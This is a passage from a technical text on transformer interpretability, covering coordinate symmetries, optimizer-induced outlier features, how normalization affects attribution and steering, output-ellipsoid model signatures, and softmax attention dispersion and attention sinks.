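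*Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* (Wang and Wang, 2026) tests the attention symmetries on GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Changes of basis that the theory allows preserved the outputs to machine precision, while changes that it forbids caused large errors. The paper counts over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a model with 110 million parameters.

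MLPs allow far fewer changes of coordinates, because their nonlinearity $g$ acts on each neuron separately. We can reorder the neurons if we reorder the columns of $W_{\text{in}}$ and the rows of $W_{\text{out}}$ in the same way, but a rotation generally changes the result. For example, if two neurons have inputs $(1,-1)$ and $g$ is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, the output is $(1,0)$. If we first rotate the inputs by the matrix $R$ above, we get $(1.4,0.2)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1,-1)$. QuaRot therefore can't fold its rotation of neuron activations entirely into the weights, and has to perform it after the nonlinearity while the model runs.

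The architecture does single out the neurons, then, and an interpreter has a reason to examine them one by one, even though many respond to several unrelated things. But the size of a neuron's activation can be arbitrary. Many current models use gated MLPs, which compute

$$\big(g(uW_{\text{gate}})\odot uW_{\text{up}}\big)W_{\text{down}}.$$

Multiplying a neuron's column of $W_{\text{up}}$ by 10 and dividing its row of $W_{\text{down}}$ by 10 makes the neuron appear ten times as active without changing the model's output. To compare two neurons, an interpreter should use the lengths of the vectors they write to the residual stream, which this rescaling doesn't change.

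### Special coordinates in trained models

The outliers that QuaRot removes seem to contradict the symmetry argument. If the architecture treats all directions in the stream alike, it's strange that trained models put their largest values in a few particular coordinates. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigated this in a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 dimensions. It counted a coordinate as an outlier if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 on a test set. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outliers.

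They also used a measure that needs no threshold, the kurtosis of the entries $X$ of an activation vector:

$$\operatorname{Kurt}(X)=\mathbb E\left[\left(\frac{X-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right].$$

If features point in random directions, the entries of an activation vector should be roughly normally distributed, with a kurtosis of about 3. A vector with a single nonzero entry out of 1,280 has a kurtosis of nearly 1,280. The trained model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. A high kurtosis therefore shows that some coordinates are special, but a kurtosis of 3 is weaker evidence that none are, since the features themselves could be normally distributed.

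Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause by elimination. They replaced LayerNorm with an RMSNorm that has one gain for all coordinates, and the outliers remained. To test whether rounding errors favored certain coordinates, they rotated the finished model. The average loss rose, but by much less than it varies between random seeds.

Finally, they trained two models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks. One model used the same rotation everywhere, while the other used a different one for each read and write. Both performed as well as the original, and in both the kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3. But in the model with one shared rotation, the outliers reappeared when they viewed the stream in the coordinates the blocks used. With separate rotations, only slight traces remained. The outliers therefore followed the coordinates in which the weights were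 stored, and depended on many layers sharing those coordinates.

This suggested that the optimizer was the cause. Most developers train with Adam, which divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. Adam's step therefore depends on the coordinates we use, whereas plain gradient descent (SGD) makes updates proportional to the gradient and takes the same step however we rotate the coordinates. Adam's first update is close to the sign of each gradient entry, so the gradient $(7,1)$ produces a step in the direction $(1,1)$. In coordinates rotated by $R$, the gradient is $(3.4,6.2)$ and the step is again $(1,1)$, which in the original coordinates is $(1.4,-0.2)$. Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam but did not claim to have proved it.

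Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so a developer could hardly use it to train a large model.

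### Training without outlier coordinates

*Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses Muon, an optimizer that works on whole matrices and needs fewer computational resources. If the gradient matrix has the singular value decomposition $G=U\Sigma V^\top$, Muon updates in the direction $UV^\top$. Rotating $G$ rotates this update in the same way, so Muon does not favor any coordinates.

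They made two further changes. One was to give each normalization layer a single gain. The other was to add a learned matrix after the embedding and another before the unembedding, because they still trained those two layers with Adam for speed. The added matrices keep coordinates that Adam favors in the embeddings from becoming coordinates of the stream, and developers can merge them into the neighboring weights after training. Park and colleagues trained versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each:

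| Training | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | 1,575.12 |
| Muon for all layers | 361.35 |
| Muon with Adam for embeddings, plus added matrices | 703.23 |
| Muon with Adam for embeddings, plus single gain | 66.69 |
| Muon with Adam for embeddings, plus both changes | 0.04 |

Adam is therefore not the only cause at this size. Separate gains also matter because each one is a weight attached to one coordinate during training, even though we can fold them into other weights afterward. In the 2023 experiments, removing the gains without replacing Adam did not help. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* also finds that both architecture and optimizer influence outliers.

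Before any rounding, the model without outliers averaged 41.4 on ten benchmarks, about the same as the Adam version's 41.5. Park and colleagues then trained both kinds of model on a trillion tokens and rounded them to four bits. The model trained with the new recipe scored 35.7, and the Adam model scored 26.5. Rotation also preserved much of the Adam model's performance. Its perplexity was 14,476 with simple four-bit rounding but 16.6 with QuaRot, which uses rotation.

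Another possible explanation is that the model uses outliers to control the scale of its other activations, since one very large entry makes normalization shrink the rest. Consistent with this, *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports that outliers fade when the model gets another way to rescale its activations. They surged during the first 10% of training and then quickly diminished when the model had an added learned scale, and they never surged when it had a learned gate on the normalized vector. The tests included a mixture-of-experts model with 24 billion parameters.

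The two explanations are compatible. A need for rescaling would explain why some direction in the stream becomes very large, but under RMSNorm with one gain, it could equally be any direction. The optimizer and the separate gains would explain why the large direction lies along a coordinate. Kurtosis detects only this alignment, so Park and colleagues' value of 0.04 does not rule out an unusually large direction spread over many coordinates. Their check for massive activations (extreme values at a few tokens, such as the first) has the same limit because it flags only single entries more than six standard deviations from the mean. Measuring the variance of the stream along its principal directions would show whether such a direction exists, since rotating the stream does not change this variance.

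### A test for claims about activations

A claim about a model's internals should remain true when we change the weights in any way that preserves the model's function. If it doesn't, the claim needs an explanation of what makes some coordinates special.

| Claim | Change that makes it false | Version that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 417 of the stream stores the language | Rotating the stream | Some direction in the stream stores the language |
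| The first entry of this head's query is large | Changing the query–key basis | The head gives this token a high score |
| In a gated MLP, neuron A is more active than neuron B | Rescaling one neuron | Neuron A writes a longer vector than neuron B |
| Neuron 12 has the same role in two models | Reordering the neurons | Some neuron in each model has this role |

*Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers* (2025) recommends reporting quantities that rotation cannot change, such as the lengths of activation vectors and the cosines between them. To compare models trained from different seeds, it first aligns their activations with a rotation. The quality of this alignment has to be measured, because separately trained models need not be rotated copies of each other.

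An ordinary linear probe doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, since rotating its direction along with the residual stream leaves its output unchanged. But some common ways of fitting a probe do depend on the coordinates. Standardizing each coordinate separately can change which direction the probe finds, and so can penalizing the sum of the absolute values of its weights, which favors directions that use few coordinates. Two researchers studying rotated copies of the same model could then get probes that differ by more than the rotation.

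A claim that depends on particular coordinates can still be justified by stating what singles them out. The nonlinearity singles out neurons, and the rotary encoding singles out pairs of query and key entries, whatever the weights. For a coordinate of the residual stream, the reason is usually the training method, so the claim describes an empirical regularity in models trained that way. According to *MUON+* (2026), Adam and its variant AdamW remain the dominant optimizers, but the developers of Kimi and GLM now use Muon. A monitor that tracks a few outlier coordinates could therefore stop working when a developer changes the training method, even if the new model behaves just like the old one.

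## What normalization removes and what it mixes

We can rotate the residual stream because normalization divides a vector by its length, which a rotation preserves. Normalization also removes that length, so a block that normalizes its input responds only to the direction of the stream. How far a component turns that direction depends on everything else in the stream.

### From vectors to directions

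By subtracting the mean, LayerNorm removes the part of the vector along $\mathbf 1=(1,\dots,1)$. Since

$$\|z-\mu\mathbf 1\|^2=\sum_{k=1}^{d}(z_k-\mu)^2=d\,\sigma^2,$$

dividing by $\sigma$ always gives a vector of length $\sqrt d$, as Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023), in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, point out. Every vector thus lands on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$ in a space of $d-1$ dimensions. The learned gain stretches this sphere into an ellipsoid, and the learned shift moves it. RMSNorm skips the subtraction, so its sphere spans all $d$ dimensions.

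Multiplying $z$ by a positive number $c$ multiplies both $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by $c$, so $N(cz)=N(z)$. Software adds a small constant $\varepsilon$, such as $10^{-5}$, under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. This makes the equality approximate, but the error is negligible unless the variance is tiny.

Take $a=(5,5,-1,-1)$ and leave out the gain and shift. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 3, so LayerNorm gives $(1,1,-1,-1)$. Doubling $a$ also doubles the mean and standard deviation, so the result is the same. RMSNorm gives about $(1.39,1.39,-0.28,-0.28)$ in both cases.

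Now let another component add $b=(4,-4,4,-4)$. The sum $(9,1,3,-5)$ has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 5, so

$$N(a+b)=\tfrac15(7,-1,1,-7)=(0.6,0.6,-0.6,-0.6)+(0.8,-0.8,0.8,-0.8).$$

The first part comes from $a$ and the second from $b$. Although $a$ has not changed, its contribution has shrunk from 1 to 0.6 in each coordinate. If a later component reads the stream with weights $w=(1,1,-1,-1)$, its reading falls from 4 to 2.4, even though $w$ is orthogonal to $b$.

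If a model applies LayerNorm before every block, a steering vector with equal entries has no effect at any strength, because it changes only the mean, which LayerNorm subtracts. A probe on the raw residual stream could still read the mean.

The stream's length still has an indirect effect. If we double the stream, the next block reads the same direction and writes the same vector, but that vector is half as large relative to the stream. In the example, doubling $a$ before adding $b$ raises the reading from 2.4 to 3.3. The whole model stays unchanged only if we scale the embedding and everything the blocks write by the same factor, so we cannot compare the absolute length of the stream between models.

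These results depend on where a model normalizes. OLMo 2 normalizes each block's output instead of its input, so the blocks read the raw stream and the argument applies only to the final output step.

Brody and colleagues argue that the geometry also helps attention. If one key is a weighted average of the others, its score is the same average of their scores, so no query can give it the highest score. On a sphere, no point is a weighted average of other points. They trained a four-layer model with an eight-dimensional stream. Without scaling, between 32% and 51% of the keys in each layer could never get the highest score; with scaling, every key could. They found the benefits mainly in small models. The guarantee is also weaker for a head narrower than the stream, because the head compares keys after projecting them into fewer dimensions, where a key can again be a weighted average of the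 others.

### Why attributions freeze the scale

No attribution can split a normalized vector into contributions that stay the same whatever else is in the stream. If contributions simply added up, $N(z+z)$ would equal $2N(z)$. But scale invariance makes it equal to $N(z)$, so $N(z)$ would have to be zero. Direct logit attribution gets around this by holding the scale at its observed value. Two other methods give different answers for the reading of 2.4 in the example:

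| Method | Credit to $a$ | Credit to $b$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale held fixed | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Gradient times vector | 1.54 | −1.54 | 0 |
| Removing one vector and recomputing the scale | 2.4 | −1.6 | 0.8 |

The total in the second row must be zero. Making a vector slightly longer does not change its normalized version, so the gradient is orthogonal to the vector. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) proves this for the final normalization and any differentiable loss. Since the stream is the sum of all components, their gradient-based credits at that point must cancel.

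*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared direct logit attribution, which freezes the scale, with the effect of subtracting a head's output from the final stream and recomputing the scale. Across the attention heads in GPT-2 Small, the average discrepancy was 49% of the average effect (95% confidence interval: 30% to 66%).

Trained models also contain neurons that act like $b$. Confidence neurons in the last MLP write large vectors that change all logits by about the same amount. A uniform change to the logits doesn't change the softmax output, so these neurons barely affect the probabilities if we freeze the scale. They work mainly by changing the scale, which determines how far apart the logits are and so how confident the model is. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activation of any one of three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium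 with its average, the loss rose.

### How far a steering vector turns the stream

If we add a vector of length $\alpha$ at a right angle to a stream vector $x$, the direction turns by an angle $\theta$ with

$$\tan\theta=\frac{\alpha}{\|x\|}.$$

Adding a perpendicular steering vector of length 10 turns a stream of length 10 by 45 degrees, but a stream of length 100 by less than 6 degrees. This matters because the stream usually grows with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple model in which $L$ layers add independent random vectors of length 1. The expected squared length is then $L$, so the stream grows roughly as $\sqrt L$. Real layer outputs are not independent, and they vary in size. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the size of layer outputs relative to the stream dropped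 sharply near the middle and stayed low until the last few layers.

A raw steering coefficient therefore means different things at different layers. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets the strength as a fraction of the current activation's length,

$$x\to x+\alpha\|x\|\hat v,$$

where $\hat v$ has length 1. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) instead reports strength relative to the typical length at each layer. That makes layers comparable, but it can mislead for unusual tokens. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues found that the first token's vector grew to a length of about 3,600, close to ten times that of other tokens. A steering vector matched to the typical length would barely turn it.

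*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) held the angle constant and varied the length of the steered vector. Task results changed little, but the stability of the generated text changed a great deal. With strong steering, longer vectors increased perplexity less. In a model that normalizes before each block, the next block receives the same direction whatever the vector's length, so the difference must arise when that block and later ones add their outputs to a longer or shorter residual stream.

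### The ellipsoid of possible outputs

At the last step, the model multiplies a normalized vector by the unembedding. If $n$ is the point on the sphere, the logits are

$$y=(n\odot\gamma+\beta)W_U,\qquad \|n\|=\sqrt d.$$

As $n$ moves over the sphere, $y$ moves over the surface of an ellipsoid whose shape depends only on $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $W_U$. The fixed length of $n$ also limits how confident the model's predictions can be, because it bounds the logits. With no shift and the gain absorbed into $W_U$, the logit for token $v$ is at most $\sqrt d\,\|w_v\|$ in absolute value, where $w_v$ is the unembedding column for that token.

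*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) uses the ellipsoid to identify which model produced an output. The test needs the probabilities of all candidate tokens at one step, but not the prompt. It undoes the final linear map and checks whether the resulting vector has the right length.

They tested Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and GPT-oss. Differences in vocabulary and output space would reveal the source, so they first projected each model's outputs into the output spaces of the others. The true source was still the closest match by several orders of magnitude. The test also distinguished the final Olmo 2 from its second-to-last checkpoint. Because of $\varepsilon$, real outputs lie slightly inside the surface, but the gap was smaller in the larger of the two models they examined.

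Forging an output requires finding a new point on the ellipsoid, and the only known way to do that without the weights is to reconstruct the whole ellipsoid. An ellipsoid in $d$ dimensions has $d(d+3)/2$ coefficients, so reconstructing it for a model with a 4,096-dimensional stream requires about 8.4 million outputs. The time needed to fit the coefficients grows as $d^6$. Finlayson and colleagues reconstructed the ellipsoid of a one-million-parameter model with 64 dimensions. By a rough extrapolation, doing the same for a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years. The researchers don't rule out a faster attack.

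Outputs lie exactly on an ellipsoid when $\varepsilon=0$, but different models can have the same ellipsoid. If a developer retrains the earlier layers without changing the final gain, shift and unembedding, the ellipsoid stays the same. An auditor could therefore check outputs against the ellipsoid to confirm which output layer produced a response, but not to confirm that the rest of the model is the one that passed a safety evaluation.

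### Removing normalization from trained models

Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the standard deviation of each token with a fixed average, which turns normalization into a linear map plus a constant. Replacing every layer at once ruined the model, so they replaced one at a time and fine-tuned in between. They also penalized differences in standard deviation between tokens. As a control, they fine-tuned the original models for the same number of steps. The losses on held-out web text were:

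| GPT-2 model | With LayerNorm | Without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 |

More fine-tuning did not close the gap. On the Pile, a broader text collection, the XL model without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130 but a median of only 1.09. A few sequences had enormous losses, probably because the model assigned nearly all probability to wrong tokens. Without the final normalization, nothing in the architecture limits the size of the logits.

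Removing LayerNorm made direct logit attribution exact, because the output step became linear. Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate the result of activation patching without running every patch. Interpreters had suspected LayerNorm of causing many of its errors, but its estimates for GPT-2 Small on 480 name-completion prompts were about as inaccurate without LayerNorm, so the errors probably come from other nonlinear steps.

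The models also became overconfident without LayerNorm. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions, a measure of uncertainty, fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and removing the confidence neurons no longer had any effect. Attributions are more exact in a version without LayerNorm, but that version handles confidence differently from the original model.

Kanavalau and colleagues distinguish the final normalization from those inside the blocks. Once the right token has the highest logit, multiplying all logits by the same factor above 1 lowers the loss. Without final normalization, training can do this just by lengthening the last vector. In their small models, the logits grew rapidly until they added a penalty that kept the vector's length near a fixed target. With the penalty, removing only the internal normalizations from models of 1 to 30 million parameters raised the loss by 0.7% to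 1.5%, and removing all of them raised it by 0.8% to 1.8%. Keeping the final normalization preserves the output ellipsoid and the limit on the logits.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) removed all 25 normalizations from a GPT-2-sized model so that an automated solver could check explanations of its circuits. The loss rose by only 0.0087. This model also used sparsemax, an alternative to softmax.

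### Training without normalization

Some designs never normalize. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replace each normalization layer with Dynamic Tanh,

$$\text{DyT}(z)=\gamma\odot\tanh(\alpha z)+\beta,$$

where $\alpha$ is a single learned number per layer. The function squashes each entry separately, without computing a mean or length. They trained LLaMA models on 200 billion tokens. The 7-billion-parameter version reached a loss of 1.60, against 1.59 with RMSNorm, and at 70 billion parameters both reached 1.45.

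Later results are mixed. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses another S-shaped function, $\operatorname{erf}(\alpha z+s)$, and matches LayerNorm's loss of 2.94 on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, where Dynamic Tanh reached 2.97. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) tested Dynamic Tanh in a model with 64 million parameters. Its loss was lower than LayerNorm's after training on one million tokens (6.82 against 9.38) but higher after training on 118 million (4.31 against 3.63). *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (Byun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) calls Dynamic Tanh fragile in deep models and brings back input statistics to keep it stable.

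The choice of design decides which guarantees an interpreter can use:

| Property | LayerNorm or RMSNorm before each reader | Fixed linear scaling | Dynamic Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers ignore the length of the stream | Yes, apart from $\varepsilon$ | No | No |
| Contributions to a reader add up without freezing anything | No | Yes | No |
| We can rotate the stream without changing the model | Yes | Yes | No |
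| The architecture bounds the logits | Yes | No | Yes |
| Logits lie on an ellipsoid | Yes, apart from $\varepsilon$ | No | No |

With Dynamic Tanh, changing one coordinate no longer affects the values a block receives for the others. Attribution still requires freezing, but it must now record one ratio $\tanh(\alpha z_k)/z_k$ per coordinate instead of one scale for the whole vector. The logits fill a bounded region instead of lying on a curved surface, so the ellipsoid test fails.

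Dynamic Tanh also applies a tanh to each coordinate of the stream separately, so a finding about a single coordinate could reflect the architecture and not just the training method.

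## What softmax attention forces a head to do

Only attention moves information between tokens. A softmax head's weights on the visible tokens always add up to one, no matter how many tokens there are or how irrelevant they are. So a head cannot keep its attention on a single token as the context grows without limit, and it must still attend to something when it has nothing to copy.

### Weighted averages

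Softmax weights are positive because exponentials are. A head writes a weighted average of the vectors $u_jW_{OV}$. This average is never longer than the longest of these vectors, and if they all have a positive component in some direction, so does the average.

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) notes that adding the same constant to every score at a position doesn't change the attention weights, just as adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the output probabilities. A score of 12 is therefore high only if other tokens score lower.

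In two situations, a head's output does not depend on its attention scores. The first token can attend only to itself, so each head there writes $u_1W_{OV}$, whatever $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are. The scores also have no effect if the prompt is one token repeated and the model adds no position vectors to its embeddings, because all the vectors in the average are then equal. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang et al., 2024) proves that every position in such a prompt has the same hidden state. Llama models add no position vectors, so their prediction after a repeated token is the same however many copies the prompt contains.

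A head's width also limits what it can copy, because $W_{OV}=W_VW_O$ passes everything through $d_h$ numbers and so has rank at most $d_h$. The models described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) have a residual stream of 2,880 dimensions and heads of width 64, so each head can copy at most a 64-dimensional part of a vector. The 64 query heads in a layer share eight sets of keys and values, so together they copy from at most $8\cdot64=512$ dimensions. If a probe finds a concept in a direction that all eight value matrices map to zero, attention in that layer can't copy the concept directly to other tokens, although the concept can still influence where the heads attend.

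As in Golden's frozen maps, a head is linear in the vectors it reads as long as its weights are held fixed.

### Repeated averaging

Repeated averaging makes vectors more alike. For example, suppose a model has only attention layers, with no residual connections, and its heads copy vectors unchanged. If the first of two tokens keeps its vector and the second puts half its attention weight on the first, the difference between their vectors halves in every layer. After ten layers, less than a thousandth of it is left.

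Without residual connections and nonlinear steps, the differences between token vectors shrink exponentially with depth. Researchers call this rank collapse, because the matrix of token vectors approaches rank one. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes this general result and traces it to Dong and colleagues (2021) and others.

Residual connections remove this guarantee. With weights that make every head output zero, the vectors pass through unchanged and don't collapse. With other weights, residual connections only slow the collapse. If we add them to the example, the first vector doubles in each layer and the difference grows by a factor of 1.5. Relative to the length of the vectors, the difference still shrinks, but each layer leaves three quarters of it instead of half. The amount of mixing in a full transformer therefore depends on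 training.

### Dispersion in long contexts

Suppose a position can see $n$ tokens, and the highest and lowest scores differ by at most $\delta$. Then every weight satisfies

$$\frac{e^{-\delta}}{n}\;\le\;a_{i,j}\;\le\;\frac{e^{\delta}}{n}.$$

If $\delta$ stays bounded while $n$ grows, every weight goes to zero. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos et al., 2024) calls this dispersion and proves that it happens in every global softmax head if the vocabulary is finite and all layers are continuous. Under these conditions $\delta$ stays bounded because a finite vocabulary gives finitely many starting vectors, and continuous functions and averages keep everything computed from them within a bounded region, whatever the length of the text.

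In models that normalize before attention, we can read the bound off the equations. The vector $u_j$ has length $\sqrt d$ once we absorb the gain into the weights, so

$$|s_{i,j}|\le\frac{d\,\|W_Q\|\,\|W_K\|}{\sqrt{d_h}},$$

where $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. Rotary encoding does not change lengths, so the bound still holds. It fails for position encodings that subtract a penalty proportional to distance, because those scores have no lower limit.

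To see how fast attention disperses, let one token's score lead all the others by $\Delta$, and let the others be equal. The leading token then has a weight of $e^\Delta/(e^\Delta+n-1)$:

| Lead | 100 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.996 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| 15 | 1.00 | 0.997 | 0.77 |

To keep the same attention weight when the context becomes a hundred times longer, the lead has to grow by $\ln 100\approx4.6$. Conversely, a lemma in *Sessa* (2026) shows that a lead of $\ln((n-1)/\varepsilon)$ is enough to hold a weight of at least $1-\varepsilon$, so a lead of about 16 secures 90% of the attention among a million tokens. A head's parameters can therefore be chosen to make it as sharp as we like at any given context length, but it becomes diffuse if the context grows long enough while those parameters stay fixed.

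The number of tokens at which this matters depends on the head. Veličković and colleagues fed a source-code file of about 4,000 tokens to Gemma 7B and measured the spread of scores in each head. The average spread was 5.8 and the largest was 32.7. A head with the average spread can't give any token among 4,000 more than 8% of its attention, while a head with the largest spread could give one token half of its attention even among more than 100 trillion tokens.

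They also trained a small model with a single head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time on sets of 16, but 89.7% on sets of 128, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. Sharpening the softmax whenever its weights were too spread out raised the figure for 1,024 items to 57.7%. The benefit is limited because a softmax with rescaled scores still spreads its weights out as the set grows.

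Dispersion limits the attention a single token can hold, but not the attention held by a group of tokens that grows in proportion to the text. If one token in every hundred has a lead of 10, those tokens together hold more than 99% of the attention at any length. A limited window also avoids the problem, because it caps $n$. Every other layer of gpt-oss attends only to the last 128 tokens, and in an ordinary softmax over a window of that size, a lead of 10 always gives a token a weight of at least 0.99. If a head has to find one particular token anywhere in the context, results from short prompts need a separate test before they can be applied to long ones.

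### When a head has nothing to copy

Many heads perform their function only on some tokens. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the special token at the beginning of the text. That special token has the shortest value vector, so the head's output is then very small. Researchers call a position an attention sink if it receives most of a head's attention regardless of its content.

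*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require such a position. In the task it studies, each sequence starts with a fixed token, followed by tokens with random content, one of which is marked as the trigger. At the trigger, the model has to output the average of all tokens from the second through the trigger, and everywhere else it has to output zero. The error is the largest deviation from the correct output over all inputs and positions.

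The first theorem concerns models with a single attention layer. For any $\varepsilon$, if the error is small enough, the first token receives a weight of at least $1-\varepsilon$ at every position except the trigger, with probability as close to one as we like. The proof rules out every other way of writing zero:

1. At the first position, the head attends only to the first token and has to output zero. The first token's value must therefore be close to zero.
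2. Now put an ordinary token $x$ right after it. The output is again zero, so either the weight on $x$ or its value $xW_{OV}$ must be small. Adding more tokens can only lower the weight on $x$. By this argument and a similar one for pairs of tokens, weight times value is small for every ordinary token in longer sequences too.
3. If the first token is not a sink, some ordinary tokens receive substantial weight, so their values must be close to zero.
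4. At the trigger, the head has to report the content of those same tokens, which $W_{OV}$ has erased. If we exchange one of them for another, the output can change only along one direction, that of the trigger's own value. The content varies in at least two directions, so the error can't be small.

The second theorem, which covers models with several layers, is weaker. It guarantees a sink in at least one layer, at one or more positions that are neither the first nor the trigger. Its proof also requires a much smaller error. If no layer has a sink, a token keeps a weight of at least $\varepsilon$ on itself in each of $D$ layers, so the proof guarantees a combined weight of only $\varepsilon^D$, and the error must be of that order. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is about $10^{-4}$ for four layers, but $10^{-36}$ for the 36 layers of gpt-oss-120b, which is far below the error any trained model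 reaches.

Ran-Milo also shows that the task itself does not require a sink. He replaces softmax with ReLU attention, which applies ReLU to each score and divides by the number of tokens after the first. He chooses $W_Q$ so that only the trigger has a nonzero query. At all other positions, every score is zero and the head outputs zero. At the trigger, all tokens after the first get equal weight, so the output is exactly their average.

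The theorems cover models with one head per layer and no residual connections, MLPs, normalization or position encoding. The restriction to one head is essential, because two heads can solve the task without a sink at any of the positions where the first theorem requires one. In one such solution, both heads spread their attention evenly over all tokens after the first at ordinary positions, and their outputs cancel because the second head's values are the negatives of the first head's. At the trigger, the second head attends to the first token instead, whose value is zero, so only the first head's average remains.

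The sink theorems therefore apply only to models of this restricted kind that perform the trigger task almost without error. Ran-Milo also trained models with several heads and residual connections on the same task. These models developed sinks too, though not in every head. Our two-head solution would have worked at ordinary positions, so the sinks in those models are an empirical regularity.

### Sinks in trained models

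Gu and colleagues define a sink head as one that gives the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. On texts of 64 tokens, 99% of the heads in Llama 3 8B and 77% of those in GPT-2 XL were sink heads. On random tokens, the figures were 91% and 70%. With one token repeated, Llama 3 8B had no sink heads. This fits the theorem about repeated tokens, since the first position then has the same state as all the others. In GPT-2 XL, whose position vectors set the first token apart, 62% of heads were still sink heads.

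Even a Pythia model with 14 million parameters has sinks. When Gu and colleagues trained a 60-million-parameter model, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Their number depended on training settings. The share of heads that were sink heads was 15% with no weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small) and 41% with a decay of 0.5.

Sinks usually occur together with massive activations, extreme values that Mingjie Sun and three coauthors described in 2024. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), Sun's team found that these values are nearly constant, always appear in the same coordinates, and occur mostly at the first token or at delimiters such as periods.

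*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how Llama and Qwen models produce massive activations. The first token attends only to itself, so the early attention layers apply the same linear map to it in every prompt. This map turns the token's vector toward a particular direction $r$. An early MLP with input $u$ then writes roughly $\lambda(u\cdot r)^2$ to a few coordinates, where $\lambda$ is very large. In the seven models tested, at least 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations at the first position, and few tokens did so later in the text. The values persist through the residual sum until one of the last layers writes their negatives.

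Normalization makes such a vector nearly the same in every prompt. Suppose one of 4,096 entries is 3,000 and the others are around 1. The root mean square is about 47, so the large entry becomes 64 and the others shrink to about 0.02. Little of the token's own content remains, so its key is also nearly the same in every prompt. Training can produce queries that match this key, which makes the token a sink.

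But massive activations and sinks can also occur separately. Sun and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each:

| Design | Perplexity | Sink heads | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Dynamic Tanh instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Heads of width 8 instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
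| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Fixed gate on each head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Input-dependent gate on each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |

With Dynamic Tanh, the model had more attention sinks than the standard model but no massive activations. When the loss covered only late positions, the model had few sinks, and its activations were ten times as large.

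The connection between massive activations and attention sinks also varies in trained models. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) changed one coordinate of the first token in Llama 3.2 1B before an early MLP. The massive activations disappeared, and the first token's average share of attention in the next layer fell from 0.89 to 0.46, which is still large. In GPT-2, *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* found that removing just the constant term added to the queries, which Llama models don't have, drastically weakened the sink.

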